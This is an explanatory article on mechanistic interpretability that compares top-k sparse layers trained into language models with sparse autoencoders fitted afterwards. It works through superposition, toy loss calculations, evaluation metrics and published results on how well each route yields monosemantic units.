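# Top-k layers trained into a model versus sparse autoencoders fitted afterwards as ways to obtain monosemantic units

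## The two routes and how they differ

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and a layer's activations together form a vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these internal numbers. They need parts small enough to describe, and the neuron seems the obvious candidate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, begin with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one property of the picture, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Researchers call such a property a feature, and a neuron that responds to just one feature monosemantic.

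Neurons in language models are rarely monosemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons is polysemantic, responding to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who knows that it fired learns very little about the text, and switching it off would disturb the model's handling of all four kinds of text. Such neurons are common. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a count in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a short explanation covering more than half the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, which is under 2%.

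The usual explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and these suffice as long as few features are present at a time. Elhage et al. tested this with a toy model that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The model kept only the two most important features when features were common, but it represented more than two, with some interference between them, when features were rare. Superposition is still a hypothesis about why neurons are observed to be polysemantic, and there may be other causes.

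If superposition is the problem, researchers can address it either during training or afterwards. One route builds the model so that only a few neurons are active at a time, in the hope that each will represent one feature. The other takes an ordinary trained model and uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find the feature directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers both in separate sections of its chapter on feature extraction and classes the training of feature-sparse models as interpretability by design. The two routes are mathematically more similar than this separation suggests.

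### One formula, two training targets

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. This is the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds to it. The MLP layer is the part of each transformer block that passes the token's vector x through a wide layer of neurons and back. It multiplies x by a matrix V_in, which gives one pre-activation per neuron, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix V_out to return to the original width. A top-k layer adds one step:

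MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies this operation to the neurons in a layer. Each neuron has a row of V_in, the input pattern that makes it fire, and a column of V_out, the value vector it adds to the residual stream when it fires. The layer's output is therefore a weighted sum of k value vectors. Designers make the layer wide to compensate for the inactive neurons. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 fire. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) instead applies TopK to the vector that a whole transformer layer passes on, which makes the residual stream itself sparse.

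The SAE route starts from a finished dense model, one in which most hidden units are active on most inputs. The researcher runs text through it, collects the activation vectors x at some chosen place, and trains a separate network to rebuild each of them:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

W_enc has many more rows than x has entries, so there are many units to choose from. These units are called latents to distinguish them from the model's neurons. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent. The formula amounts to a claim that the dense model's activation vector is roughly a constant plus k of these directions.

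Both formulas multiply by a matrix, select k numbers, and multiply by another matrix. The extra bias terms and the ReLU make little difference. Bricken and colleagues consider this similarity an advantage of SAEs. A much stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations, whereas a network built like an MLP layer should be about as powerful as an MLP layer.

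The two routes use different training objectives. A model with a top-k layer is trained on next-token cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Gradients from this loss update the whole model, so every other layer adapts to the k-unit limit. The SAE is trained on squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², using activations x from a frozen dense model, and its loss doesn't include next-token prediction. A large direction in x therefore counts for more in the SAE's loss than a small one, even if only the small one matters to the prediction.

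The transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, uses the same formula but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. It also leaves the dense model frozen, but it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation vector at one point in the model.

| | Top-k layer | Top-k SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the token's vector x | a frozen activation vector x | the frozen input x of an MLP layer |
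| Target | the next token | the same vector x | the frozen output y of that layer |
| Loss | cross-entropy | ‖x − x̂‖² | ‖y − ŷ‖² |
| Weights that training changes | the whole model's | the SAE's | the transcoder's |
| What later layers work with | the sparse output | the full dense vector | the full dense output |

Top-k selection is older than the language models it is now used on. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) proposed an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, in which only the k largest hidden activations are kept. This selection was the network's only nonlinearity. They worked with images of handwritten digits and toys, and judged the features by how well a classifier performed with them, not by whether a person could name them. They also encountered a problem that affects both modern routes. When k is small, training strengthens the few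 units selected early on, while the others are never updated and stay dead. They addressed this by lowering k from 100 to 15 over the first half of training.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK in SAEs fitted to the activations of language models, up to GPT-4, largely for practical reasons. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues had used a plain ReLU with an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations, to push most latents to zero. That penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large, and researchers have to find by trial the penalty that gives the sparsity they want. With TopK, they set the number of active latents directly. Korznikov and his co-authors say they modelled their own layer on these SAEs, but their layer applies TopK inside the language model itself.

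Other SAEs use different rules for choosing the active latents. Gated SAEs decide which latents are active separately from how active they are. JumpReLU SAEs set to zero every latent that falls below its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n samples, so one sample can use a single latent and another more than 80. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same k for every token is probably not the best choice, and all three methods avoid doing so.

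### An example with six units

Suppose a layer has six units, k is 2, and some input produces the pre-activations (3.1, 0.4, 2.2, −1.0, 1.9, 0.1). TopK returns (3.1, 0, 2.2, 0, 0, 0).

The top-k layer then outputs 3.1v₁ + 2.2v₃, where v₁ and v₃ are the value vectors of the first and third neurons. Without selection, the same weights would also have added 0.4v₂ + 1.9v₅ + 0.1v₆. The fifth neuron's activation of 1.9 was almost as large as the third's 2.2, but its contribution never enters the residual stream, so no later layer can use it. A later layer can still read the input x and might compute something similar from it. If the missing contribution mattered for predicting the next token, the model's loss goes up, and training changes the weights until either the model predicts well enough without it or the fifth neuron makes the top two.

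Suppose the same six numbers are the pre-activations of an SAE's latents. The reconstruction is 3.1d₁ + 2.2d₃ + b_dec, where d₁ and d₃ are the directions of the two surviving latents. The 1.9 is missing again, but only from the SAE's description of x. The dense model still computes with the full vector x, including whatever the fifth latent had picked up. The difference between x and the SAE's output is the reconstruction error. It may not equal 1.9d₅, because the directions overlap and were trained with only two latents active at a time, but it is part of what the dense model computes with. The two latents therefore give a researcher an incomplete account of the dense model's unaltered computation. In the top-k layer, the two active neurons account for the layer's whole output, but the limit has changed what the model computes.

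The selection can also silence a unit whose own input has not changed. If the fifth pre-activation rises from 1.9 to 2.3, the third unit drops from 2.2 to zero. Explaining why a unit is silent may therefore require looking at the other units' pre-activations. In the top-k layer, such a drop makes the model's output jump, while in the SAE it affects only the description.

### What the comparison turns on

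In the rest of the comparison, we ask whether the model computes with these units, whether each unit has one meaning, and whether this is the model we wanted to understand.

A top-k layer's neurons have a stronger claim to be the model's real units than an SAE's latents do, because they are part of the model and the layer's output is a sum over the active ones with no remainder. Korznikov and colleagues therefore treat their model's neurons as a known answer against which to test SAEs. An SAE's latents are a hypothesis about the dense model and may be wrong. Takahashi and colleagues give the example of a researcher who searches the latents for one that represents the Golden Gate Bridge and finds none. The SAE may have missed it, or the model may never have represented the bridge as a distinct pattern, and the researcher cannot tell which from the SAE alone.

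Neither design guarantees one meaning per unit, because limiting how many units are active does not restrict what each one responds to. Bricken and colleagues argue that next-token cross-entropy can favour a neuron that serves two features. Both routes therefore require experiments to check what the units mean.

The SAE route examines the dense model that people already use, while the top-k route trains a new model with different weights. The new model may reach the same predictions in a different way, so findings about it carry over to the dense model only if the two compute similarly, which requires separate evidence. This concern doesn't apply if people will deploy the top-k model itself. The main question is then how much worse it performs than the dense model.

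### How researchers measure these things

None of the three questions can be answered by direct measurement, so the studies report proxies. The simplest is L0, the number of active units per token. For a top-k layer or a top-k SAE, the researcher sets L0 by choosing k, though it is slightly lower if fewer than k pre-activations are positive. With BatchTopK, the researcher sets the average L0 over tokens, while for ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs the average results from training. Comparing two SAEs on any other measure makes little sense unless their L0 is about the same, because more active latents make reconstruction easier.

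Normalised reconstruction error (NMSE) is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. An NMSE of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than predicting the average. A lower NMSE does not necessarily mean better latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent at every point of the space, but those latents would be uninteresting.

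A more demanding test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions in the middle of a forward pass, runs the later layers on those, and records how much the next-token loss rises. Whatever the SAE omits now affects the later layers, as the missing 1.9 did in the top-k layer. Many papers report the result as the fraction of loss recovered, on a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and the intact model scores 100%. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that nearly anything looks good by comparison. If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the zeroed one 13.0, and the one with reconstructions 3.3, the fraction recovered is 97%, yet a rise of 0.3 may be a large drop in quality for a language model. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model to that higher loss.

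A model with top-k layers has no reconstruction to swap in, so the performance lost to sparsity shows up in the model's own predictions. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A rise in loss of 0.3 multiplies perplexity by about 1.35 whatever the starting point, so the same rise adds more to a high perplexity than to a low one. A weak model may have simple neurons just because it has learnt only simple things, so the better studies compare the neurons of loss-matched models, meaning a sparse and a dense model with equal prediction loss.

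Whether a unit has one meaning is the hardest thing to measure, and most of the evidence comes from the automated interpretability score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the original version in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron from texts on which it fires. A language model then uses only that explanation to predict, token by token, how strongly the neuron fires on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method, called simulation, takes a lot of compute. Variants that take less require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the language model judges whether a passage contains anything that activates the unit, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage do. Korznikov and his co-authors use a version that gives the language model 20 held-out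 examples per neuron, half of them active, so guessing scores 0.5.

These scores have known faults, some of which bear directly on the choice between the routes. One is that they reward explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The method of Bills and colleagues gives the explanation "stop" a high score, although it covers many cases where the unit does not fire. The problem gets worse as units become more specific, which is the aim of both routes.

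Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to relying on written explanations to judge interpretability. A low score may mean that the unit has no clear meaning, or only that the explainer did poor work, and some patterns are easy to see but hard to describe in a sentence. Their alternative is an intruder test, in which a judge sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. People got 65% right on 56 latents, against 20% for guessing, and their scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is decent agreement, but the sample was small and the authors served as the human judges.

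In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on 500 SAE latents from GPT-2 small, all from Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAE latents and their scores. The site cuts each positive example around the token on which the latent fires most strongly, so the middle token is nearly always marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, and never reads the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative items) of 0.979. The language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. Chen had to rebuild the marks from the site's code, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the negative marks are placed at random. There is little sign that the language models used the cue, since they rarely followed it on the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each scorer).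 The cue may well not have inflated the stored scores, but they are less impressive when a rule with no access to the explanation does better, so Chen's advice to print the two side by side seems right.

Chen also cites a finding by van der Ben and colleagues that the settings of the scoring pipeline affect the scores more than the SAE's architecture does. If a top-k model from one paper and an SAE from another have different scores, the gap may therefore come from the pipelines alone. Only studies that put both kinds of unit through the same test provide much evidence about how they compare.

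Finally, a good score shows only correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations from Bills and colleagues, in part by checking whether intervening on a neuron changed how the model treated the concept named in the explanation. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Circuit measures do intervene on the model, by setting neurons to zero. A circuit is a small set of connected units that suffices to produce a given behaviour, such as a particular next token after a particular prompt. Korznikov and colleagues define two ratios. Faithfulness is the token's probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, divided by its probability in the intact model. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's own neurons set to zero instead. If the intact model gives a token 0.80,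 the circuit alone 0.72, and the model without the circuit 0.08, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. The name "completeness" is misleading because lower is better. A high value means that the model can still produce the token by other means, which the circuit leaves out. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit, on balance, lower the token's probability.

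## Why sparse activation need not give neurons one meaning

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train language models whose neurons seldom fire, and gave this up in favour of SAEs. They had expected a model without superposition to predict text less well, but thought it would still be worth studying. They came to think that the approach fails for a more basic reason, because cross-entropy can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

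### The one-neuron example

The argument uses a toy model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines the next token, so a model that could distinguish all four would predict perfectly. This model's prediction depends only on whether its neuron is on, so it can make just two different predictions, and some features must share one.

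Suppose the neuron fires on A alone. When A is present, the model predicts token A with certainty and the loss is zero. On the other three quarters of the inputs, the best prediction gives B, C and D a probability of one third each, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, its activation distinguishes A and B from C and D, but not the two features within each pair. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, on every input. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, and there is no superposition, since with one neuron no feature can spread over several.

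A yes-or-no signal carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. A neuron that fires on half the inputs lowers the loss by 0.69, while one that fires on a quarter of them lowers it by 0.56. Bricken and colleagues argue that even when only one neuron in a layer is active at a time, the loss can be lower if that neuron fires for several features. They infer that language models will generally do better by representing many features ambiguously than by representing a few cleanly.

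They worked out only those two losses. The variants that follow are arithmetic on the same toy model, and their results depend heavily on its premises, one of which is that the four features are equally common. If A instead makes up half of all inputs and the other three a sixth each, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.55 and firing on A and B gives 0.61, so the monosemantic neuron does better. The two losses are equal when A makes up 40% of inputs. Few features of text are nearly that common. Arabic script, one of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail, makes up 0.13% of their training tokens, so a neuron that fired only on Arabic would be silent almost all the time.

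### Adding neurons

The number of neurons matters more. Suppose the toy model has three neurons, of which at most one fires. The layer then has four states, including the silent state in which no neuron fires. With four features, each neuron can represent one and the silent state can represent the fourth. The loss is then zero, which no polysemantic arrangement can beat. With eight features and the same three neurons, a polysemantic arrangement has the lower loss again. Assigning two features to each state gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, as before. If each neuron represents only one feature, the silent state has to cover the remaining five, and the loss is (5/8) ln 5, about 1.01.

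The same sum for eight features and other numbers of neurons gives:

| Neurons (at most one active) | States | Loss if each neuron has one feature | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of polysemantic neurons shrinks as the layer widens. It disappears at six neurons, where only two features have to share a state, and that state can be the one in which no neuron fires. The argument therefore applies when features outnumber the available states, and the natural remedy is to widen the layer. It is hard to say in advance how wide the layer must be, since nobody knows how many features text has.

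Real text usually contains several features at once, so designers let more than one neuron fire, which again gives the model a reason to use one neuron for several features. Two neurons that can fire separately or together have four joint states, enough to represent four features with zero loss, but each neuron then fires for two of the features. If each neuron kept to one feature, the other two features would share the state in which neither neuron fires, and the loss would be 0.35. Real top-k layers allow far more combinations. The layer that Korznikov and colleagues built, with 8 of 8,192 neurons active, has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of active neurons. A model can therefore tell features apart by combinations of neurons even when it has far fewer neurons than features.

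Even a layer with room for every feature may not end up monosemantic. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument that polysemanticity can arise incidentally in a network with enough capacity to avoid it, and can then be stable. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits Lecomte and colleagues with showing two incidental causes, noise in the neurons and regularisation for sparsity. The second is a problem for anyone who hopes to train monosemantic models by regularising for sparsity. The same paper cites Scherlis and colleagues, who suggest that when capacity is short, the best solution tends to make the less important features share neurons. If they are right, a wide layer might give the features that matter most for prediction neurons of their own and leave the rest mixed.

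### The models that Anthropic trained

Brian Chen, a co-author of Bricken, trained models for sparse activation until their neurons typically fired in isolation. He devised the one-neuron example after finding that these neurons were still polysemantic. The team went as far as one-hot activations, where only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. They report that this eliminated superposition but did not produce cleanly interpretable neurons.

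The paper reports almost nothing else about these models. It gives no losses, layer widths, interpretability scores or count of polysemantic neurons. A reader therefore can't answer the question the arithmetic raises, which is whether the layers were too narrow for the features in the text.

Chen and Chris Olah later described two of the neurons in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of short notes that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Both neurons come from one-layer models in which the researchers had encouraged sparse activations through regularisation, not a top-k layer.

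One neuron responded mainly to three kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron fired to distinguish the three cases, yet the model made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream still carried information about the token. The output layer receives that information along with the neuron's contribution. Chen and Olah describe the neuron as being in superposition with the residual stream. In the toy model, the neuron was the only source of information, so sharing it always left some ambiguity. Here the rest of the model resolves the ambiguity, so sharing does much less harm.

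To rule this out, they trained another model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it, which severely hurt performance. They found polysemanticity even on inputs where only one neuron fired. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", where it predicted "acy", so the two cases could be distinguished by activation strength.

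Their example shows how one neuron can represent three features with almost no loss. The neuron's activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the output layer gives the three corresponding tokens the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A's token scores highest. At x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B's token does. At x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C's token does. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes each prediction nearly certain, which brings the loss close to zero.

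This weakens the reply from width. Extra neurons remove the advantage of sharing, but if a neuron can encode several features by how strongly it fires, sharing may not increase the loss either, and the loss then gives no reason to use the extra neurons. A top-k layer limits how many neurons fire but not how strongly, so its design does not exclude such a code. Still, two neurons show only that this can happen and are little evidence of how common it is. The high interpretability scores that Korznikov and colleagues later reported for their top-k model are also evidence against the claim that the whole approach is unworkable.

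### Squared error and the case for SAEs

Bricken and colleagues limited their conclusion to models trained on cross-entropy. Repeating the four-feature example with squared error shows why. The target for token A is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other targets follow the same pattern. If the neuron fires on A alone, the error is zero when A is present. Otherwise the model outputs a third for each of B, C and D, and the error is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The average over all inputs is (3/4)(2/3) = 1/2. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model outputs a half for each token in the pair that contains the correct one, and the error is always (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, the same as the average when the neuron fires on A alone.

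When g out of n equally common features share a state, they add (g − 1)/n to the squared error and (g/n) ln g to the cross-entropy. Squared error therefore depends only on how many states are in use. With eight features and three neurons, it is 1/2 whether the features split evenly among the states or five of them share the silent state. Cross-entropy increases more than proportionally with group size, so it penalises the large leftover group that strictly monosemantic neurons create.

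Bricken and colleagues took the SAE's squared-error loss as a reason to expect that sparsity could make its latents monosemantic, although it had not done so for the language model's neurons. They add that squared error favours the monosemantic solution for some distributions of feature importance. They point out that if the SAE had the same problem as the model, its latents could also be in superposition, and the researcher would be no closer to finding monosemantic units.

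But a tie only removes the pressure towards shared latents. It creates no pressure against them, so the outcome depends on details that the example leaves out. Some of these details favour monosemantic latents. If A's vector is twice as long as the others, a latent that fires on A alone still gives a loss of 0.5, while one that fires on A and B gives 0.875. The L1 penalty in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs also helps, because it penalises activation, and a latent that fires on A alone is active half as often as one that fires on A and B. A top-k SAE has no such penalty. Other details work against monosemantic latents. If the vectors for A and B are 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular, a latent that covers both gives a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.42 for the best latent that covers one feature.

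Jermyn, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had already seen what training does when several solutions have the same loss. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers, with about eight features present in each input, and trained a small network to recover them by minimizing squared error. The network had 1,024 hidden neurons, twice the number of features. Because the researchers had made the features themselves, they could check each neuron directly by activating one feature at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

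Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate compared, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. Jermyn and his co-authors also started every neuron with a negative bias, so that only strong input would make it fire. This made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with no rise in loss. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well. Each network still had about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons computed a rough linear copy of the input.

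Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. With more neurons than features, the more monosemantic networks had slightly lower loss than the polysemantic ones. With 256 to 512 neurons they had slightly higher loss, and with 128 or fewer there was no visible difference. This broadly fits the counting argument, and Jermyn and colleagues tentatively hold that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons. However, starting training with a negative bias increased the number of monosemantic neurons even in narrow layers, so initialization matters as well as width.

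These results don't answer the cross-entropy argument, since all three tasks use squared error. They do show that equally good solutions can differ greatly in how readable they are, and that a researcher can't tell from the final loss which one training has found. Bricken and colleagues later wrote that follow-up work on more realistic tasks had shown that the equal losses were specific to the original task, but they gave no figures for that work either.

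### What monosemantic latents cost an SAE

In the four-feature example, only one feature is present at a time. Features of real text often occur together, and then squared error can favour polysemantic latents too. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) analyses this case using three quantities. An SAE's rate is the average number of active latents, and its distortion is the squared reconstruction error. Its polysemanticity measures how far the latents' directions are from those of the true features. Each latent scores 1 minus the squared cosine between its direction and that of the nearest true feature, and the SAE's polysemanticity is the average of these scores. A latent that points along a feature scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular features scores 1/2.

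Their central example has three features, i, j and k, and an SAE with two latents that can both be active at once. The monosemantic SAE gives one latent to j and one to k, and does not represent i. The alternative SAE keeps the latent for k, but its other latent fires only when i and j are both present. This alternative has lower distortion when i and j occur together more often than j occurs without i.

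Suppose, as an illustration, that i and j occur together in 30% of inputs, each occurs alone in 5%, k occurs alone in 40%, and 20% contain none of the three. If every feature's vector has length 1, the monosemantic SAE has a distortion of 0.35, because it always misses i, which is present in 35% of inputs. The SAE with the joint latent misses i or j only when one occurs without the other, so its distortion is 0.10. It also has a lower rate, averaging 0.70 active latents per input instead of 0.75. Training on reconstruction would therefore favour a latent that stands for two features.

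Extra width helps here, but using it raises the rate. An SAE with a third latent can give each feature its own latent and reconstruct everything, with a distortion of zero and a rate of 1.10. This fails if a top-k limit allows only one active latent, because inputs with both i and j need two monosemantic latents at once. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the rate and distortion of a monosemantic SAE always add up to the average number of features present (1.10 in this example). Any latent that such an SAE adds therefore raises the rate by exactly as much as it lowers the distortion. A joint latent avoids this tradeoff because it reconstructs two features with one active latent.

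The paper's most general theorem states that a tighter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This follows almost from the definitions, since a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the resulting increase in rate or distortion may be zero. The proof that requiring monosemanticity makes rate or distortion strictly worse assumes that the best SAE within the given rate is polysemantic. It also assumes perpendicular features that are either present or absent, and latents that are exact sums of such features. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are simplifications, not claims about real activations.

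They did find the same pattern in a small experiment that relaxes some of the assumptions. They trained top-k SAEs on 20 artificial features in a six-dimensional space, where the features cannot all be perpendicular, and added a penalty for polysemanticity. The rate or the distortion was higher when the penalty was stronger. Other researchers have found related faults in SAEs trained on real language models. One is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover.

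Mencattini and colleagues reason that if tight limits on rate and distortion push SAEs towards polysemantic latents, a good measure of interpretability should improve as those limits loosen. They tested nine published measures on top-k SAEs for Gemma, Google's family of open language models. The automated interpretability score worsened as the limits loosened in 89% of the comparisons, whereas a random measure would do so in half. The score may not track monosemanticity. However, the theorem concerns the most monosemantic SAE possible within each set of limits. The SAEs tested were not trained to be as monosemantic as possible, so they could violate the predicted order even if the score were accurate.

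## Experiments that train top-k layers into language models

Anthropic never published losses or interpretability scores for the sparse models that Brian Chen trained. Two later teams put top-k layers into language models and measured how well the models predict text and what their neurons respond to. Takahashi and colleagues trained general-purpose models with up to about a billion parameters, while Korznikov and colleagues trained much smaller models that write children's stories.

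### Where each design is sparse

Takahashi and his co-authors trained models based on Llama, Meta's open architecture, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a residual stream 1,024 or 2,048 entries wide. Every layer except the last two passes on only its 64 largest activations, which is 6% of the entries in the narrower models and 3% in the wider ones. They trained each model on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Each has a dense counterpart of the same width and depth.

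Phasing in the limit improved training. Over the first 20% of training steps, each layer multiplies the activations outside its top 64 by a factor α that falls steadily from 1 to 0. In the earlier six-unit example, the losing activation of 1.9 would pass through unchanged at first, shrink to 0.95 halfway through the phase-in, and reach 0 at the end. Makhzani and Frey had lowered k gradually for a similar reason.

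The last two layers are dense to preserve performance. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity on held-out text was 19.40 when every layer was sparse, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end and 16.13 with two. The fully dense model reached 14.67.

Korznikov and colleagues instead applied the limit inside the MLP layers and not to the residual stream. Their models have five layers, a residual stream of 256 entries, and M × 256 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote, using about 4.9 billion tokens for each model. They trained one model for each combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five sparsity settings (K of 8, 16, 32 or 64, or no limit), 35 in total. All 35 share one random seed, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

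The main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer (0.1%) fire on each token. The team ruled out a wider model because too many of its neurons were dead. Every 1,000 steps, they reinitialised neurons that almost never fired, but 22.9% of neurons were still dead at M = 64 and K = 8, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

### What the limit costs

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the limit does not materially degrade performance, and they describe the accuracies of their largest model as within a few points of the dense one. Their own results for that model, with 24 layers and width 2,048, contradict this:

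| Test | Guessing | Dense | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, WikiText | | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| Perplexity, LAMBADA | | 22.24 | 31.91 |
| LAMBADA accuracy (last word of a passage) | near 0% | 38.81% | 35.11% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 64.06% | 32.62% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25% | 29.52% | 21.42% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 25% | 37.49% | 27.90% |
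| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 25.40% | 27.80% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50% | 53.20% | 52.33% |

The guessing rates are based on the number of answer options, which is usually four but two in WinoGrande. On ARC-Easy, the dense model scores 39 points above guessing and the top-k model less than 8. On HellaSwag, the margin falls from 12.5 points to 2.9. The two models score alike on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but the dense model barely beats guessing there, so its margin could hardly shrink. Only the LAMBADA accuracy fits the paper's description.

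The rise in perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 is a rise in loss of 0.22. The dense 24-layer model with half the width has a perplexity of 11.76, so the top-k limit raises perplexity about as much as halving the width of the residual stream. Yet that narrower dense model scores 56.27% on ARC-Easy, while the top-k model scores 32.62%. Either perplexity on educational text doesn't reflect much of the damage or something is wrong with the accuracies.

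Some of the accuracies in the paper's appendix are probably copying errors, so the perplexities are safer evidence. The models with k = 8 and k = 64 have identical accuracies on all six tests, to two decimal places, and the model with k = 128 has exactly the same accuracies as the dense model. The weak ARC-Easy results can't all be copying errors, though, since the six top-k models in the main comparison score between 29.8% and 35.5% and the six dense models score between 50% and 64%.

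The top-k limit raises the loss more in deeper models. At width 2,048, it adds 0.09 in the 8-layer model, 0.17 in the 16-layer model and 0.22 in the 24-layer model. The 24-layer top-k model predicts slightly worse than the 8-layer dense model of the same width, which has a perplexity of 11.22, and the same is true at width 1,024. Extra layers apparently help much less when each can pass on only 64 numbers.

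Raising k above 64 improves perplexity surprisingly little. In the 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity falls from 18.75 at k = 8 to 16.13 at k = 64, but then only to 15.81 at k = 512, where half of all entries are active. The increase from 64 to 512 closes less than a quarter of the gap to the dense model. Sparsity alone can hardly explain the remaining gap. The ReLU used with TopK in this design may contribute, because it removes negative values from the residual stream, which a dense Llama model can use. The paper has no experiment that separates the two effects.

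Korznikov and colleagues measured the cost across their whole grid and summarised it in a formula for the validation loss:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the MLP layer's width M lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons K lowers it by about 1%. A wider layer can therefore compensate for fewer active neurons. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032. To cancel that increase, M^(−0.038) has to shrink by the same factor, so M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

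That figure is rough. The ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents give values from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. This error of 0.025 is more than half the 0.044 difference in loss that the formula predicts between K = 64 and K = 8.

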